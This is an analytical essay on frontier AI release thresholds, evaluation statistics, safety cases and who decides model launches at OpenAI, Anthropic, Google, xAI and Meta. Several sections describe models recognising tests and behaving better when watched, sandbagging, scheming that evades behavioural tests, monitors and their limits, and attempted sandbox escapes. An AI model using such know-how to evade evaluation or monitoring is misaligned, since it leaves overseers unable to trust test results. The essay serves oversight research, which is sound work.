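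Reaching an alert threshold leads to closer analysis, with outside experts if needed, but doesn't establish that the model has reached the critical level. ConductAtlas' *Cyber Alert Threshold Disclosure*, part of a database that tracks changes in companies' documents, records that Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyber ability. In April 2026 Google also introduced lower "tracked" levels for harm that would be significant but not severe. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, which Google updated that month, describe these levels as a way to spot less extreme risks sooner. An outside assessment, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls them an improvement but finds that the framework still depends on the company's internal judgement.

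### Where the chain breaks

Some dangers have no release threshold. OpenAI tracks a field only if it can measure the relevant ability and the danger is plausible, severe, new compared with 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) removes persuasion from the framework and puts several other abilities, including a model's capacity to undermine its own safeguards, into a research category without High or Critical levels. This is sensible enough, since a developer can't set a threshold for an ability it has no way to test, but it leaves OpenAI without a release threshold in some of the areas it understands least.

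The chosen threat scenario may also be the wrong one. Koessler and colleagues think it is extremely difficult to map every way an ability could lead to harm, and suggest starting with a few important scenarios. If the scenario involves a novice working alone, the tests will focus on what a novice doesn't know. They could miss the danger from a model that is a mediocre teacher but can solve the one problem holding up a half-competent team.

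The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that, as worded, the High threshold in biology might mean enabling 0.01 per cent of novices or all of them. It also questions the word "automating" in the cyber threshold, because a model could make human attackers far more effective long before it could replace them. Both criticisms seem right, and neither problem would be hard to fix with more specific wording. METR's template, for example, specifies eight-hour expert challenges and a 50 per cent success rate.

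A model reaches the first level of Google's threshold for AI research when it "has been used" to accelerate AI development well beyond historical rates. Google can be certain of this only after using the model internally for some time, which is late for a test meant to guide security and deployment. Google doesn't rely on test scores alone and may also use what it knows about its own rate of progress. OpenAI's Critical level has a similarly delayed indicator, several months of faster progress, but also one that could come earlier, the existence of a superhuman research agent.

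The proxy test is probably the weakest part of a release threshold. In 2025 xAI, the company behind the Grok models, listed four public tests of dangerous ability. One, WMDP, consists of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Another, BioLP-bench, requires the model to find a single fatal mistake inserted into a laboratory protocol. A model could score very well on both and still be of little use to a beginner who contaminates every culture, because neither test measures how much the model helps a beginner do the lab work.

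Such tests can show that a model is harmless in some respect. If it can't find an obvious error in a written protocol, it is unlikely to guide a novice through weeks of laboratory work. Researchers call this a rule-out evaluation, because only a low score is conclusive. The method works well while models are weak. Once they improve enough to get nearly everything right, the test stops being useful and the developer needs more expensive evidence. OpenAI calls its version "deep dives", which can include attacks by human experts, assessments by outside organisations and studies in which people attempt real laboratory work.

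A low score is convincing only if the testers have drawn out the model's full ability. OpenAI tries to do this by using the most capable settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the best available scaffolding (software that gives a model tools and organises its work). It still treats the result as a lower bound, since someone may find a better technique soon after launch. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that a release decision needs an upper bound. A developer can get one by adding a safety buffer, a cautious allowance for what better techniques would reveal, but OpenAI's 2025 framework doesn't mention one. Google's alert thresholds provide such a buffer, as does the safety margin that the EU Code requires.

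### Treating a threshold as reached

When rule-out tests can no longer rule out dangerous abilities, a developer may still have no proof that its model has them. Anthropic was in this position in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. At the time, it grouped its protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 was the ordinary standard, while ASL-3 required stronger security for the model's weights and stronger measures against catastrophic misuse. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in force allowed Anthropic to release a model with ASL-2 protections only if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the capability thresholds.

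Under this wording, failing to show that a model was far from the threshold was enough for Anthropic to apply ASL-3, even if it had not found the model dangerous. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the preceding model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had not needed ASL-3, but that Anthropic began preparing the protections because it expected that later models might need them. Anthropic then launched Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 without having established that the model had crossed the threshold. *Activating ASL3 protections* describes this as deploying a model under a higher standard than the company was sure it needed. Anthropic also concluded that Claude Opus 4 did not require anything stricter than ASL-3.

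Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, explained the stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 to TIME in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. Anthropic feared that the model could help a novice terrorist make a far more destructive weapon than he could otherwise. The company didn't claim to know that the model could do this, but felt it was close enough to "bias towards caution". It could relax the protections if further testing showed they weren't necessary.

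The rule makes sense because wrongly withholding ASL-3 may help someone commit mass murder, which is far worse than Anthropic spending money unnecessarily and probably blocking some legitimate questions from biologists. The rule also lets a developer act before it has the results of a long laboratory study. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) follows the same logic, stating that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra.

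"Rule out" also needs a standard, because nobody can exclude a risk completely, and neither company has published a figure for how sure it must be. The rule is also much easier to follow when the next set of safeguards is ready. Anthropic had spent months preparing for ASL-3, so a cautious finding disrupted its plans relatively little. A company without suitable safeguards would have to delay the launch or stop development, so it would have a strong motive to decide that it could rule out the danger.

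Anthropic has since made its levels less central. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy matched capability levels with required protections and committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't provide them in time. Since its February 2026 rewrite, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has devoted its main chapters to a Frontier Safety Roadmap and to Risk Reports, which outsiders review in some cases, and has covered the ASLs in an appendix. Anthropic had already promised, when it launched Claude Opus 4.5, to report on the risk of sabotage for every clearly more capable frontier model so that it wouldn't rely on threshold assessments alone. It published one of these reports for Claude Opus 4.6. Written reports can cover much more than a threshold can, including safeguards and the model's tendencies, but they bring back the difficulty of estimating risk.

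### xAI's numbers

A developer that wants a numerical criterion will find behaviour easier to work with than risk, because it only has to define a failure and count. Few companies have published a numerical behaviour threshold. xAI (2025) published two in its *Risk Management Framework* of 20 August, both as conditions for deployment:

- The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries on biology and chemistry, from a set of questions that xAI developed with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio.
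- The model must be dishonest less than 1 time in 2 on MASK, a test that compares what a model says when asked neutrally with what it says under pressure to lie.

xAI kept both limits in the version of its framework dated 30 December 2025 (xAI, 2025) but removed them from the one that took effect on 30 June 2026 (xAI, 2026). In the 2026 framework, the company promises to release a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, with a margin of safety, and to base the final decision on all the available evidence. It gives no figures, although in 2025 it said it planned to add more numerical thresholds.

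The old limits were precise but not demanding. If a model answers 5 per cent of the time and each attempt is independent, a user who asks for a restricted piece of information in twenty different ways has about a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one answer. In practice the attempts wouldn't be independent, because a model may refuse some questions however the user phrases them and answer others readily. The average rate doesn't show which questions those are, and xAI does not publish the question set.

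The MASK limit was even weaker, since a model that lied in 49 per cent of the test's cases would have met it. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment and that meeting either limit is little evidence of safety. The post also quotes xAI as saying that the MASK results of Grok Code Fast 1 raised no serious concerns because the model was meant for programming and would not be widely used as a general assistant, but it notes that the written criterion made no exception for programming models. A developer that defines a threshold in advance has to write down such exceptions before the test.

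A limit also applies only to the behaviour it is set for. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (April 2026) reports that the model answered almost no harmful requests in ordinary chat, and only 1 or 2 per cent when the user tried a jailbreak. But when the model acted as an agent, it complied with 30 per cent of the harmful tasks in the AgentHarm test, and 33 per cent of attempts to hijack it with planted instructions succeeded. xAI had no published limit for either test, so these results didn't count against the release under its numerical criteria.

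Even a well-chosen behaviour threshold may give an agent's opening a file without permission the same weight as its deleting a customer's database, unless the developer sets separate limits for serious failures. The number of failures also depends on how much the model is used. A model that fails once in 1,000 tasks will fail about 1,000 times a day if it performs a million tasks daily.

### What a hundred trials can show

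Because a test samples a model's behaviour, luck affects the result. Take a criterion close to xAI's limit on restricted queries: the model may fail at most 5 times in 100 independent trials. If its true failure rate is p, its chance of passing is the sum of the chances of getting exactly 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 failures:

P(pass) = Σ C(100, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 0 to 5

Here C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 100 trials are failures. A model with a true failure rate of 8 per cent, well over the intended limit, passes about 18 per cent of the time. One with a true rate of exactly 5 per cent passes about 62 per cent of the time. A model with a true rate of 3 per cent, which should pass, is rejected about 8 per cent of the time.

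With five independent attempts, as in the earlier agent-test example, the model with the 8 per cent failure rate has a probability of 1 − 0.82⁵, or about 63 per cent, of passing at least once. A team acting in good faith might adjust the training after each failed test and retest until a version passes. Even if none of the adjustments helped, the team would more likely than not see a pass within five versions and believe it had fixed the model. Pooling the results would reveal the problem, because five equally bad versions would have less than a 1 per cent chance of producing 25 or fewer failures in 500 trials.

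A developer could also set a stricter pass mark. To be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below 5 per cent, it would have to allow no more than 1 failure in 100 trials. But the model with a 3 per cent failure rate, which is good enough, would then fail the test about four times in five. The only way to reduce both kinds of error at once is to run more trials, which takes little time and compute for short questions but a lot for tasks that take an agent several hours.

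Rare failures require the largest tests. If a model has no failures in n trials, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below p once (1 − p)ⁿ falls to 0.05. For small p, this takes about 3/p trials. Supporting a claim of less than 1 failure in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and a claim of less than 1 in a million takes about 3 million. The aviation limit would require about 3 billion flight-hours without a failure. Aircraft engineers avoid such long tests by calculating a system's failure rate from those of its parts and backups, but nobody can yet do this for the components inside a neural network.

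All these figures assume that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Running ten tasks ten times each produces 100 results, but a model that mishandles one task may mishandle it every time, so the effective sample is closer to ten. The tasks also have to resemble the work that customers will assign. Even a very large test of only programming tasks would provide little evidence about an agent that handles medical records.

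### Models that recognise a test

Running more trials makes a result more precise but doesn't correct bias, and a model that can tell when it is being tested may bias the result heavily. xAI acknowledges this problem in both of its 2025 frameworks. A model might recognize a test from an implausibly tidy file system, a fictional company name or a temptation that seems too convenient.

If the model that fails 8 per cent of the time in real use recognised 80 per cent of the trials as tests, behaved perfectly in those and failed at its usual rate in the rest, its failure rate across the whole test would be 1.6 per cent. It would then meet the limit of 5 failures in 100 trials more than 99 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent if it recognised none. With 10,000 trials, the developer would measure the 1.6 per cent very accurately but still underestimate the failure rate after launch.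 If the model recognised every test, 3,000 trials without a failure would be no evidence about its failure rate in real use.

A model may score low on a capability test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. This particularly undermines rule-out evaluations, which treat a low score as evidence that the model lacks the ability. A high score is still informative, since a model can't fake a working attack on a computer system. OpenAI's 2025 framework proposes either finding a way of testing that overcomes sandbagging or assuming a cautious upper bound on what the model could have scored if it had tried.

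A bad result on a behaviour test can be hard to interpret because a model that recognises a situation as fictional might treat the task as a game and do something it would never do to a real customer. A developer could be right to discount that failure, but it could use the same excuse for any result it disliked. If it intends to exclude trials that the model recognised as fictional, it should set the rule for doing so before it looks at the scores.

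A model might also misbehave so rarely that no feasible test would catch it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* raises this possibility about a model that is trying to subvert its safeguards, and concludes that behavioural testing can't provide strong evidence against such scheming. One of the levels Google tracks covers part of this problem. A model reaches it when it has enough awareness of its situation, and enough skill at avoiding basic oversight, that Google can't rule out that it would significantly undermine human control.

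Developers are trying to make tests harder to recognise. xAI is working on more natural test environments, and OpenAI replays records of real programming work. Developers can also count only the trials in which the model showed no sign of recognising a test, which assumes that any suspicion would show in its reasoning. This greatly reduces the sample. If a developer starts with 100 trials, discards 80 and sees no failures in the remaining 20, it can claim only that the true failure rate is below about 14 per cent.

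## How developers judge that safeguards are sufficient

A developer can usually still launch a model that has reached a capability threshold if its safeguards are good enough. When OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it promised stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk, but it set no figure for the risk that may remain. By November 2026, OpenAI was asking at each stage whether a model's combined protections were sufficient for its capabilities and level of access. Access matters because a classifier that is adequate for fifty vetted biologists may be far too weak for a hundred million unvetted users.

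Google DeepMind, Meta and the EU Code also leave the developer to judge how much risk is acceptable. Anthropic's 2025 policy, since rewritten, required a written case that the company had reduced the risks from models that might pursue their own goals "to acceptable levels" (quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans*, 2025). Researchers also have difficulty defining acceptable risk. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) uses "safe enough" interchangeably with "does not pose unacceptable risk".

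All these standards require that little risk remain. METR's template instead specifies some of the evidence, such as thousands of hours of attacks without a universal jailbreak. An outsider could check whether a developer has that evidence, though it doesn't guarantee that the risk is low. A developer can't meet a standard for remaining risk just by completing prescribed steps, but it usually decides for itself whether it has met the standard.

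OpenAI's wording may soon change. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds largely dating from 2023.

### What the evidence can support

Red-team hours are easy to report, but it is also easy to read too much into them. Suppose testers attack a model for 3,000 hours and never find a universal jailbreak. By the earlier rule for rare failures, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that such testers would find one less than once in 1,000 hours on average. At that rate, there could still be up to about 100 discoveries if the public spends 100,000 hours attacking the model in its first month. An hour from an unmotivated contractor also adds as much to the total as an hour from a gifted specialist, so a developer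 should report who the testers were and how much they knew about the safeguards.

Developers need to consider refusal rates and classifier results together. Suppose a model refuses 95 per cent of harmful requests that use a jailbreak, and a separate classifier misses 2 per cent of them. If the two fail independently, 1 request in 1,000 gets past both. But a jailbreak that works on the model may also work on the classifier. In the worst case, the model answers every request that the classifier misses, and 20 in 1,000 get through. The developer can measure how much the failures overlap only by attacking the model and classifier together.

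The share of traffic the classifier screens matters too. If it catches 98 per cent of the dangerous requests it screens, but screens only 90 per cent of traffic because some business customers are exempt, it stops about 88 per cent of all dangerous requests.

A security audit checks whether protections exist and work at the time of the audit, but someone may change a setting later. OpenAI therefore also has its strongest models continuously attack its research systems.

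OpenAI has also halted work when it found its security inadequate. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that after the Hugging Face break-in, the company stopped frontier models in its research clusters from doing any work that could execute code or use tools capable of reaching the internet. It then assessed each workload before letting it resume. In August, a significant number of workloads were still waiting to move to more secure environments.

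Outside testers reduce the developer's control over the evidence, provided they get enough access. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they will receive some of the material OpenAI's researchers use, including unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi praises the choice of assessors but objects that they will get less than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

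Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. An employee's concerns might therefore never become public, although Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

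### Residual risk, safety margins and marginal risk

Even with good evidence, a developer must still decide how much risk is acceptable. It can compare the residual risk with a fixed limit, and can also require a safety margin between its estimate and that limit. Or it can consider only the marginal risk, which is what the model adds to the risk from other models already available.

A hypothetical developer, Larch, has a new model that could help novices make a biological weapon. Larch estimates that, with all safeguards working, there is a 6 in 100,000 chance each year that someone will use the model to carry out a mass-casualty attack they couldn't have managed without AI. Larch's limit for this risk is 10 in 100,000, but it believes the true risk could be three times its estimate. A rival has already published the weights of a model that would have been enough for five out of six of these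 attackers.

| Standard | Larch's figure per 100,000 | Limit per 100,000 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual risk | 6 | 10 | Release |
| Residual risk with a threefold safety margin | 18 | 10 | Do not release |
| Marginal risk | 1 | 10 | Release |

Larch could release the same model with the same safeguards under two of these standards but not the third. If the rival had not published its weights, Larch's marginal risk would be 6 instead of 1, and with a threefold margin the model would fail the marginal-risk standard too.

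Google DeepMind's framework already takes into account what rivals' models can do. A single launch judged this way may add little danger, but the risks from many launches can add up. If twenty developers release models in turn, and each adds 1 in 100,000 to the risk from everything already available, every launch is well within Larch's limit, but the total added risk is twice that limit.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic and finds that developers make it worse by choosing different baselines, such as human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's previous model or a competitor's model. European transport regulators also compare new systems with existing ones, and require a new system to add no more risk than the state of the art. That comparison is safer when the existing trains have already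 passed a strict safety regime, which the rival's model in Larch's case need not have done.

A fixed baseline, such as the 2021 tools in OpenAI's High threshold for biology, would prevent much of this drift. A developer could also publish both numbers, so that readers see a small marginal risk alongside the larger risk it adds to.

Ziosi and colleagues leave three questions about acceptance criteria open. The first is how to tie the criteria to actual harms, including harms that don't show up in a model's performance and that capability thresholds therefore miss, such as violations of fundamental rights. The second is how to keep risk estimates comparable between companies and sensitive to the build-up of risk across the industry. The third is how to weigh competing aims when many of the effects are hard to quantify.

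Cost-benefit analysis works poorly for such trade-offs when uncertainty is high or when nobody can put a price on the harms. Ziosi and colleagues mention robust decision-making, which planners use for climate and disaster risks, but note that its suitability for frontier AI is largely untested. Larch could use it to compare a full release, a release to verified biologists and a delay across many possible futures, including one with twice as many attackers and one in which the classifier works half as well as expected. Larch would still have to decide what counts as an acceptable result before choosing an option that achieves one in most of these futures.

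### A safety case, step by step

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It makes the developer set out why it believes the safeguards are sufficient, so that a critic can attack a particular step. Larch's case might look like this in outline:

| Part | Larch's outline |
|---|---|
| Claim | Over the next six months, offering the model through Larch's own service will keep the residual risk of a mass-casualty biological attack by novices below 10 in 100,000 a year. |
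| Argument | A novice needs about 30 difficult answers. The safeguards block so many requests that Larch will notice and ban him before he gets them. He can't run the model elsewhere because only Larch has the weights, and he can't easily return because Larch checks users' identities before answering advanced biology questions. |
| Evidence | Results of attacks on the whole system; 3,000 red-team hours without a universal jailbreak; a trial of how quickly staff spot planted suspicious accounts; a security audit; a study of novices attempting harmless laboratory tasks with the model's help. |
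| Conditions of validity | Nobody finds a universal jailbreak, the classifier screens all traffic, the weights remain secure, and Larch adds no new tools. If any condition fails, Larch stops answering advanced biology questions until it has a new case. |

Suppose Larch bans a user after 20 blocked requests. If 1 harmful request in 1,000 gets past the safeguards, the user has about a 2 per cent chance of getting at least one answer in the first 20 attempts. If the refusals and the classifier fail together and 20 in 1,000 get through, that chance rises to about 33 per cent, but the user is still unlikely to get anywhere near 30 answers.

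A universal jailbreak would defeat this argument because it could give him all 30 answers without a single blocked request to alert Larch. Even 3,000 hours of testing can't rule out that the public will find one within days. Larch's case is therefore incomplete, even if its refusal rate is high. The company also needs to show, with separate evidence, that it can detect and close a jailbreak quickly. If it can't, it should restrict who may ask about biology.

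### The objections from safety engineering

Britain formally introduced safety cases for the nuclear industry in 1965, and many other industries have since adopted them. AI researchers cite this history as a reason to use them for frontier models. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that what these researchers call a safety case leaves out much of the method used in other industries. If so, the record in those industries is weak evidence about whether the AI version will work.

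Feakins and colleagues object most strongly to the timing of AI safety cases. Safety engineers begin a case at the start of development and maintain it until the system goes out of use. In aerospace, a system is safe to use because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and tests are only part of the argument. Feakins and colleagues find that most AI safety cases start from a finished model and rest on testers' failure to find anything seriously wrong. Larch's outline has the same fault. It doesn't cover whether Larch could have removed dangerous biology from the training data, which might have made some of the later safeguards unnecessary.

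They also find gaps in the reasoning. For example, one published template cites evidence for its claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, but gives no argument connecting the two. That argument would have to explain why a low test score means the model lacks the ability, which is often the most doubtful part of the case.

Another objection is that if a developer counts only events that cause thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, it is unclear when a model that pursues a slightly wrong goal becomes a hazard. Feakins and colleagues propose that developers record such problems early, in a hazard log that tracks each hazard and what the developer has done about it.

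Clymer and colleagues, who wrote one of the founding papers on AI safety cases, propose turning successful arguments into hard standards. Feakins and colleagues oppose this. They value the method because it lets engineers adapt the argument to each system. A developer could accept this view and still set release criteria in advance, by fixing the claim and the risk limit but letting the argument and evidence vary from model to model.

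The objection about timing is persuasive, though AI developers have less control over their designs than aircraft engineers do. Even after filtering the training data, developers may need tests to find out whether the model still has the ability. Feakins and colleagues accept that many quantitative methods from safety engineering may not transfer. Their own example is also weak. To reduce the risk from biological and similar weapons, they propose training the model on human preferences and then training it to reason about safety rules before it answers. They don't estimate how much risk would remain, and one jailbreak might defeat both measures because both rely on training.

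Their answer to extreme risks has a similar gap. They observe that even a negligible chance of human extinction seems to carry infinite severity, and they turn to the British test of whether the cost of further safeguards is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. But if the harm were infinite, no finite cost would be grossly disproportionate, and the developer could never stop adding safeguards. Someone has to put a finite value on the harm or set a separate limit on its probability.

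The researchers whom Feakins and colleagues criticise don't appear to have published a direct reply. Some of the earlier work anticipates the objection about timing. Buhl and colleagues, for example, briefly discuss steps across a system's whole life. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge this but consider the treatment too slight. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that safety cases damage people's thinking and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues respond that a proper safety case consists largely of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. They share his concern about "paper safety", where a company uses the document merely to approve a decision it has already made.

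Whether a company avoids paper safety depends partly on its culture. Feakins and colleagues argue that evidence about an organisation's culture matters for stronger models as well as weaker ones. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before resigning, is likewise concerned about culture and thinks OpenAI hurries from one launch to the next with too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). OpenAI responds that it keeps strengthening its safety practices. Robinson's is only one person's account, but outsiders use the reports he wrote to judge these launches.

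### Deciding before a training run continues

In August 2026, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while it tested its safeguards in smaller runs. Reinforcement learning is the part of training where a model attempts tasks and the developer rewards good results. On 28 September, the company proposed making a safety review a regular step before such work. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI's long-term aim is a full safety case, but it acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be difficult because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

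The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* explains the technical part of the proposal. Developers would check the training tasks for ways a model could cheat and be rewarded for it. They would track how often the model recognises a test and set thresholds that block further work. They would attack their own sandboxes using versions of the model from partway through training, keep records that nobody can alter, and have a monitor that automatically pauses a run and alerts someone on call.

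thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, lists the organisational part, which includes written dissents that imagine how the run might fail, approval by named senior staff, a complete account of residual risks, and public disclosure after incidents. He considers the proposal far better than existing practice but doubts that it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also count a model's attempt to break a rule as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. That seems right, because a blocked escape shows that the sandbox worked but weakens the claim that the model is aligned.

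Before a training run, a developer can't test the finished model as it could before a launch. It has to judge safeguards from smaller runs and earlier versions, and the new model may develop abilities that none of them had. The case that safeguards are sufficient can also go out of date during the run, because training keeps changing the model. A single approval at the start is therefore inadequate, and the developer needs to decide in advance what would make it stop the run.

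Stopping should also be easier at the earlier decision, because the developer hasn't yet used the computing time for the run and customers aren't yet waiting for the product. Deciding before training also protects outsiders from accidents during it, and the Hugging Face break-in showed that they need this protection. thezvi quotes the security researcher Sean Heelan, who thinks OpenAI starts from the position that training must go ahead and that it will try to minimise incidents. Heelan would allow training only with a guarantee that it won't interfere with other businesses or public infrastructure. thezvi would tolerate some interference if the possible damage were limited and OpenAI could and did pay for it, but not if the damage might be unlimited. A developer making a safety case for training has to choose between these standards before anyone can judge whether its evidence is enough.

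Because OpenAI can't yet rely on alignment during training, such a case depends heavily on containment and monitoring. InfoCom reports OpenAI's finding that monitoring becomes harder as models grow more capable. It is also harder when dangerous actions are rare. If 1 action in 100,000 is dangerous, and a monitor catches 99 per cent of dangerous actions but wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of safe ones, only about 1 alert in 100 is real. Staff have to investigate the false alerts too, without coming to assume that every alert is false.

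Safeguards also have to work quickly. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should then pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. An agent could therefore continue for about an hour even if OpenAI met both time limits. The monitoring also adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing cost of the activity it covers, which gives a developer a reason to monitor less.

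Apollo will test part of such a case from outside by examining four claims: that training didn't encourage OpenAI's models to subvert their developers' intentions, that demanding tests don't provoke subversion, that the models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The last claim supports the two before it, because a model that can hide its reasoning could also pass the tests and leave no suspicious record. METR will separately assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run.

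OpenAI's September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or public deployment. Feakins and colleagues had already warned against making a separate safety case for each stage of a model's life, because decisions at one stage affect the risks at another. For example, a developer might accept an imperfectly aligned model during training because the sandbox will contain it. Once the model leaves the sandbox, that argument no longer applies, and the developer needs new evidence before its own staff start using the model.

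## Who makes the release decision and who can overrule it

How strict a launch criterion is depends on who applies it, because phrases such as "sufficiently minimized" leave so much to judgement. A safety researcher who loses nothing by a delay may interpret the same test results differently from an executive who has promised customers a release date.

### One decision at OpenAI

OpenAI describes its procedure in an appendix to its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, and its May 2026 legal framework still refers to that appendix. Suppose the company has a new model that may have reached the High threshold for cybersecurity, and the chief executive hopes to launch it in three weeks.

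Evaluators run the automated tests and put the scores into a Capabilities Report, along with anything that affects how to interpret them. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, which can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for a deeper study. In this case, the group decides that the model has crossed it. The group then reviews a Safeguards Report, which covers the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protections against each, how well they work, and the remaining risk.

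At this point the group can recommend deployment, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose an alternative. For example, if it finds that a classifier misses too many attacks disguised as routine security work, it might recommend offering the model only to vetted security firms until engineers fix the problem. The group is supposed to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible", so it is more likely to propose a restricted launch than to oppose release altogether.

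The recommendation goes to "OpenAI Leadership", which means the chief executive or someone he designates. He makes the go/no-go decision and accepts any residual risk on the company's behalf. He can also decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". This rule is reasonable because leadership may need to restrict a dangerous model without waiting for a committee, but it also allows the chief executive to launch on the original date.

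It's unclear whether that launch would break the framework. OpenAI promises not to deploy a High model until it has sufficiently minimized the risk, and it makes the advisory group responsible for assessing whether it has. But leadership makes "all final decisions", so the chief executive could disagree with the group and claim he had kept the promise. OpenAI records the group's decision and reasoning internally, and employees can ask for a summary. For major launches, the company commits to publishing its reasons for deploying, but not to disclosing that the group advised against it.

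The group isn't very independent either. Leadership appoints its members for one-year terms, chooses its chair and decides whom to reappoint, so a member who wants another term depends on the executive whose launch she is reviewing. The chair makes any final decision the group needs, so even a majority of members may not be able to make an objection the group's official view.

The board is the real check on the chief executive. When OpenAI (2024) formed the board's Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, chief executive Sam Altman was one of the four directors leading it, so the committee would have reviewed decisions by one of its own members. In its *Update on safety and security practices*, OpenAI made it an independent oversight committee chaired by Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. Company leadership briefs the committee on the safety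 evaluations for major releases. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that oversees the company, added Paul Christiano, who had evaluated frontier models for the US government.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. The news agency UNB quotes Kolter as saying that agreements made during OpenAI's corporate restructuring confirm the committee's authority to delay or block a release until safeguards are in place. Kolter sits on the non-profit's board but is only an observer on the for-profit company's board, which keeps him somewhat removed from the launch schedule. A memorandum from California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, entitles him to attend the for-profit board's meetings and see all safety-related information.

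Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever used its power. If it never has, the directors may be too deferential, or executives may be holding back weak launches because they expect a refusal. OpenAI could help outsiders tell the difference by publishing the number of launches the committee has delayed, without naming the models. The framework sets no waiting period between the chief executive's decision and the launch. If the committee meets after the launch, it can still press for a rollback, but people will already have been using the model.

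### The same roles at other developers

Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer had to agree that a model was far enough from a capability threshold, or well enough protected, to go ahead. Before proceeding, they had to send their decision and the supporting reports to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the directors. Neither body had to approve the launch, but both would learn of it in time to object. Anthropic used these rules when it launched Claude Opus 4 and rewrote the policy in February 2026.

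The officer could therefore refuse a launch that the chief executive wanted. But the officer in 2025, Jared Kaplan, was also Anthropic's chief scientist and a co-founder. He was less directly responsible for the launch date than the chief executive, but he still had an interest in the outcome.

Google DeepMind doesn't name the body that decides whether to release a model, so an outsider can't tell who could block a launch or whether that person is also responsible for shipping the model on time. The company was a little more specific in February 2025, when it gave examples of the bodies that would approve its response to an alert threshold, including its AGI Safety Council.

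Meta (2025) was also vague about who decides. Research and product teams reviewed the residual risk, with reviewers from other disciplines as needed, so the product teams helped review their own launch. "A leadership team" then approved the release or asked for more tests or safeguards. Meta's 2026 framework is better because it names the officers who assign the risk level. Of these officers, the Chief AI Officer presumably also has to deliver the models, while the Director of Alignment and Risk sounds better placed to object to a release.

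A safety officer who decides alone might refuse too often, because people would blame her for a disaster but rarely for a useful medical tool that arrived a year late. A chief executive has the opposite problem, because the company earns the revenue from a launch while much of the possible harm falls on people outside it. Requiring both to agree makes a reckless launch harder but causes some unnecessary delays. The separation of roles in the EU Code's model structure doesn't by itself give the executive who monitors risk a veto.

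### When a rival releases first

A chief executive who wants to launch despite weak safeguards may not need to reject any advice, because OpenAI can lower the requirement itself. The 2025 framework covers the possibility that another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may reduce the safeguards it requires in that field, but only if:

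- it judges that doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the change; and
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support this claim.

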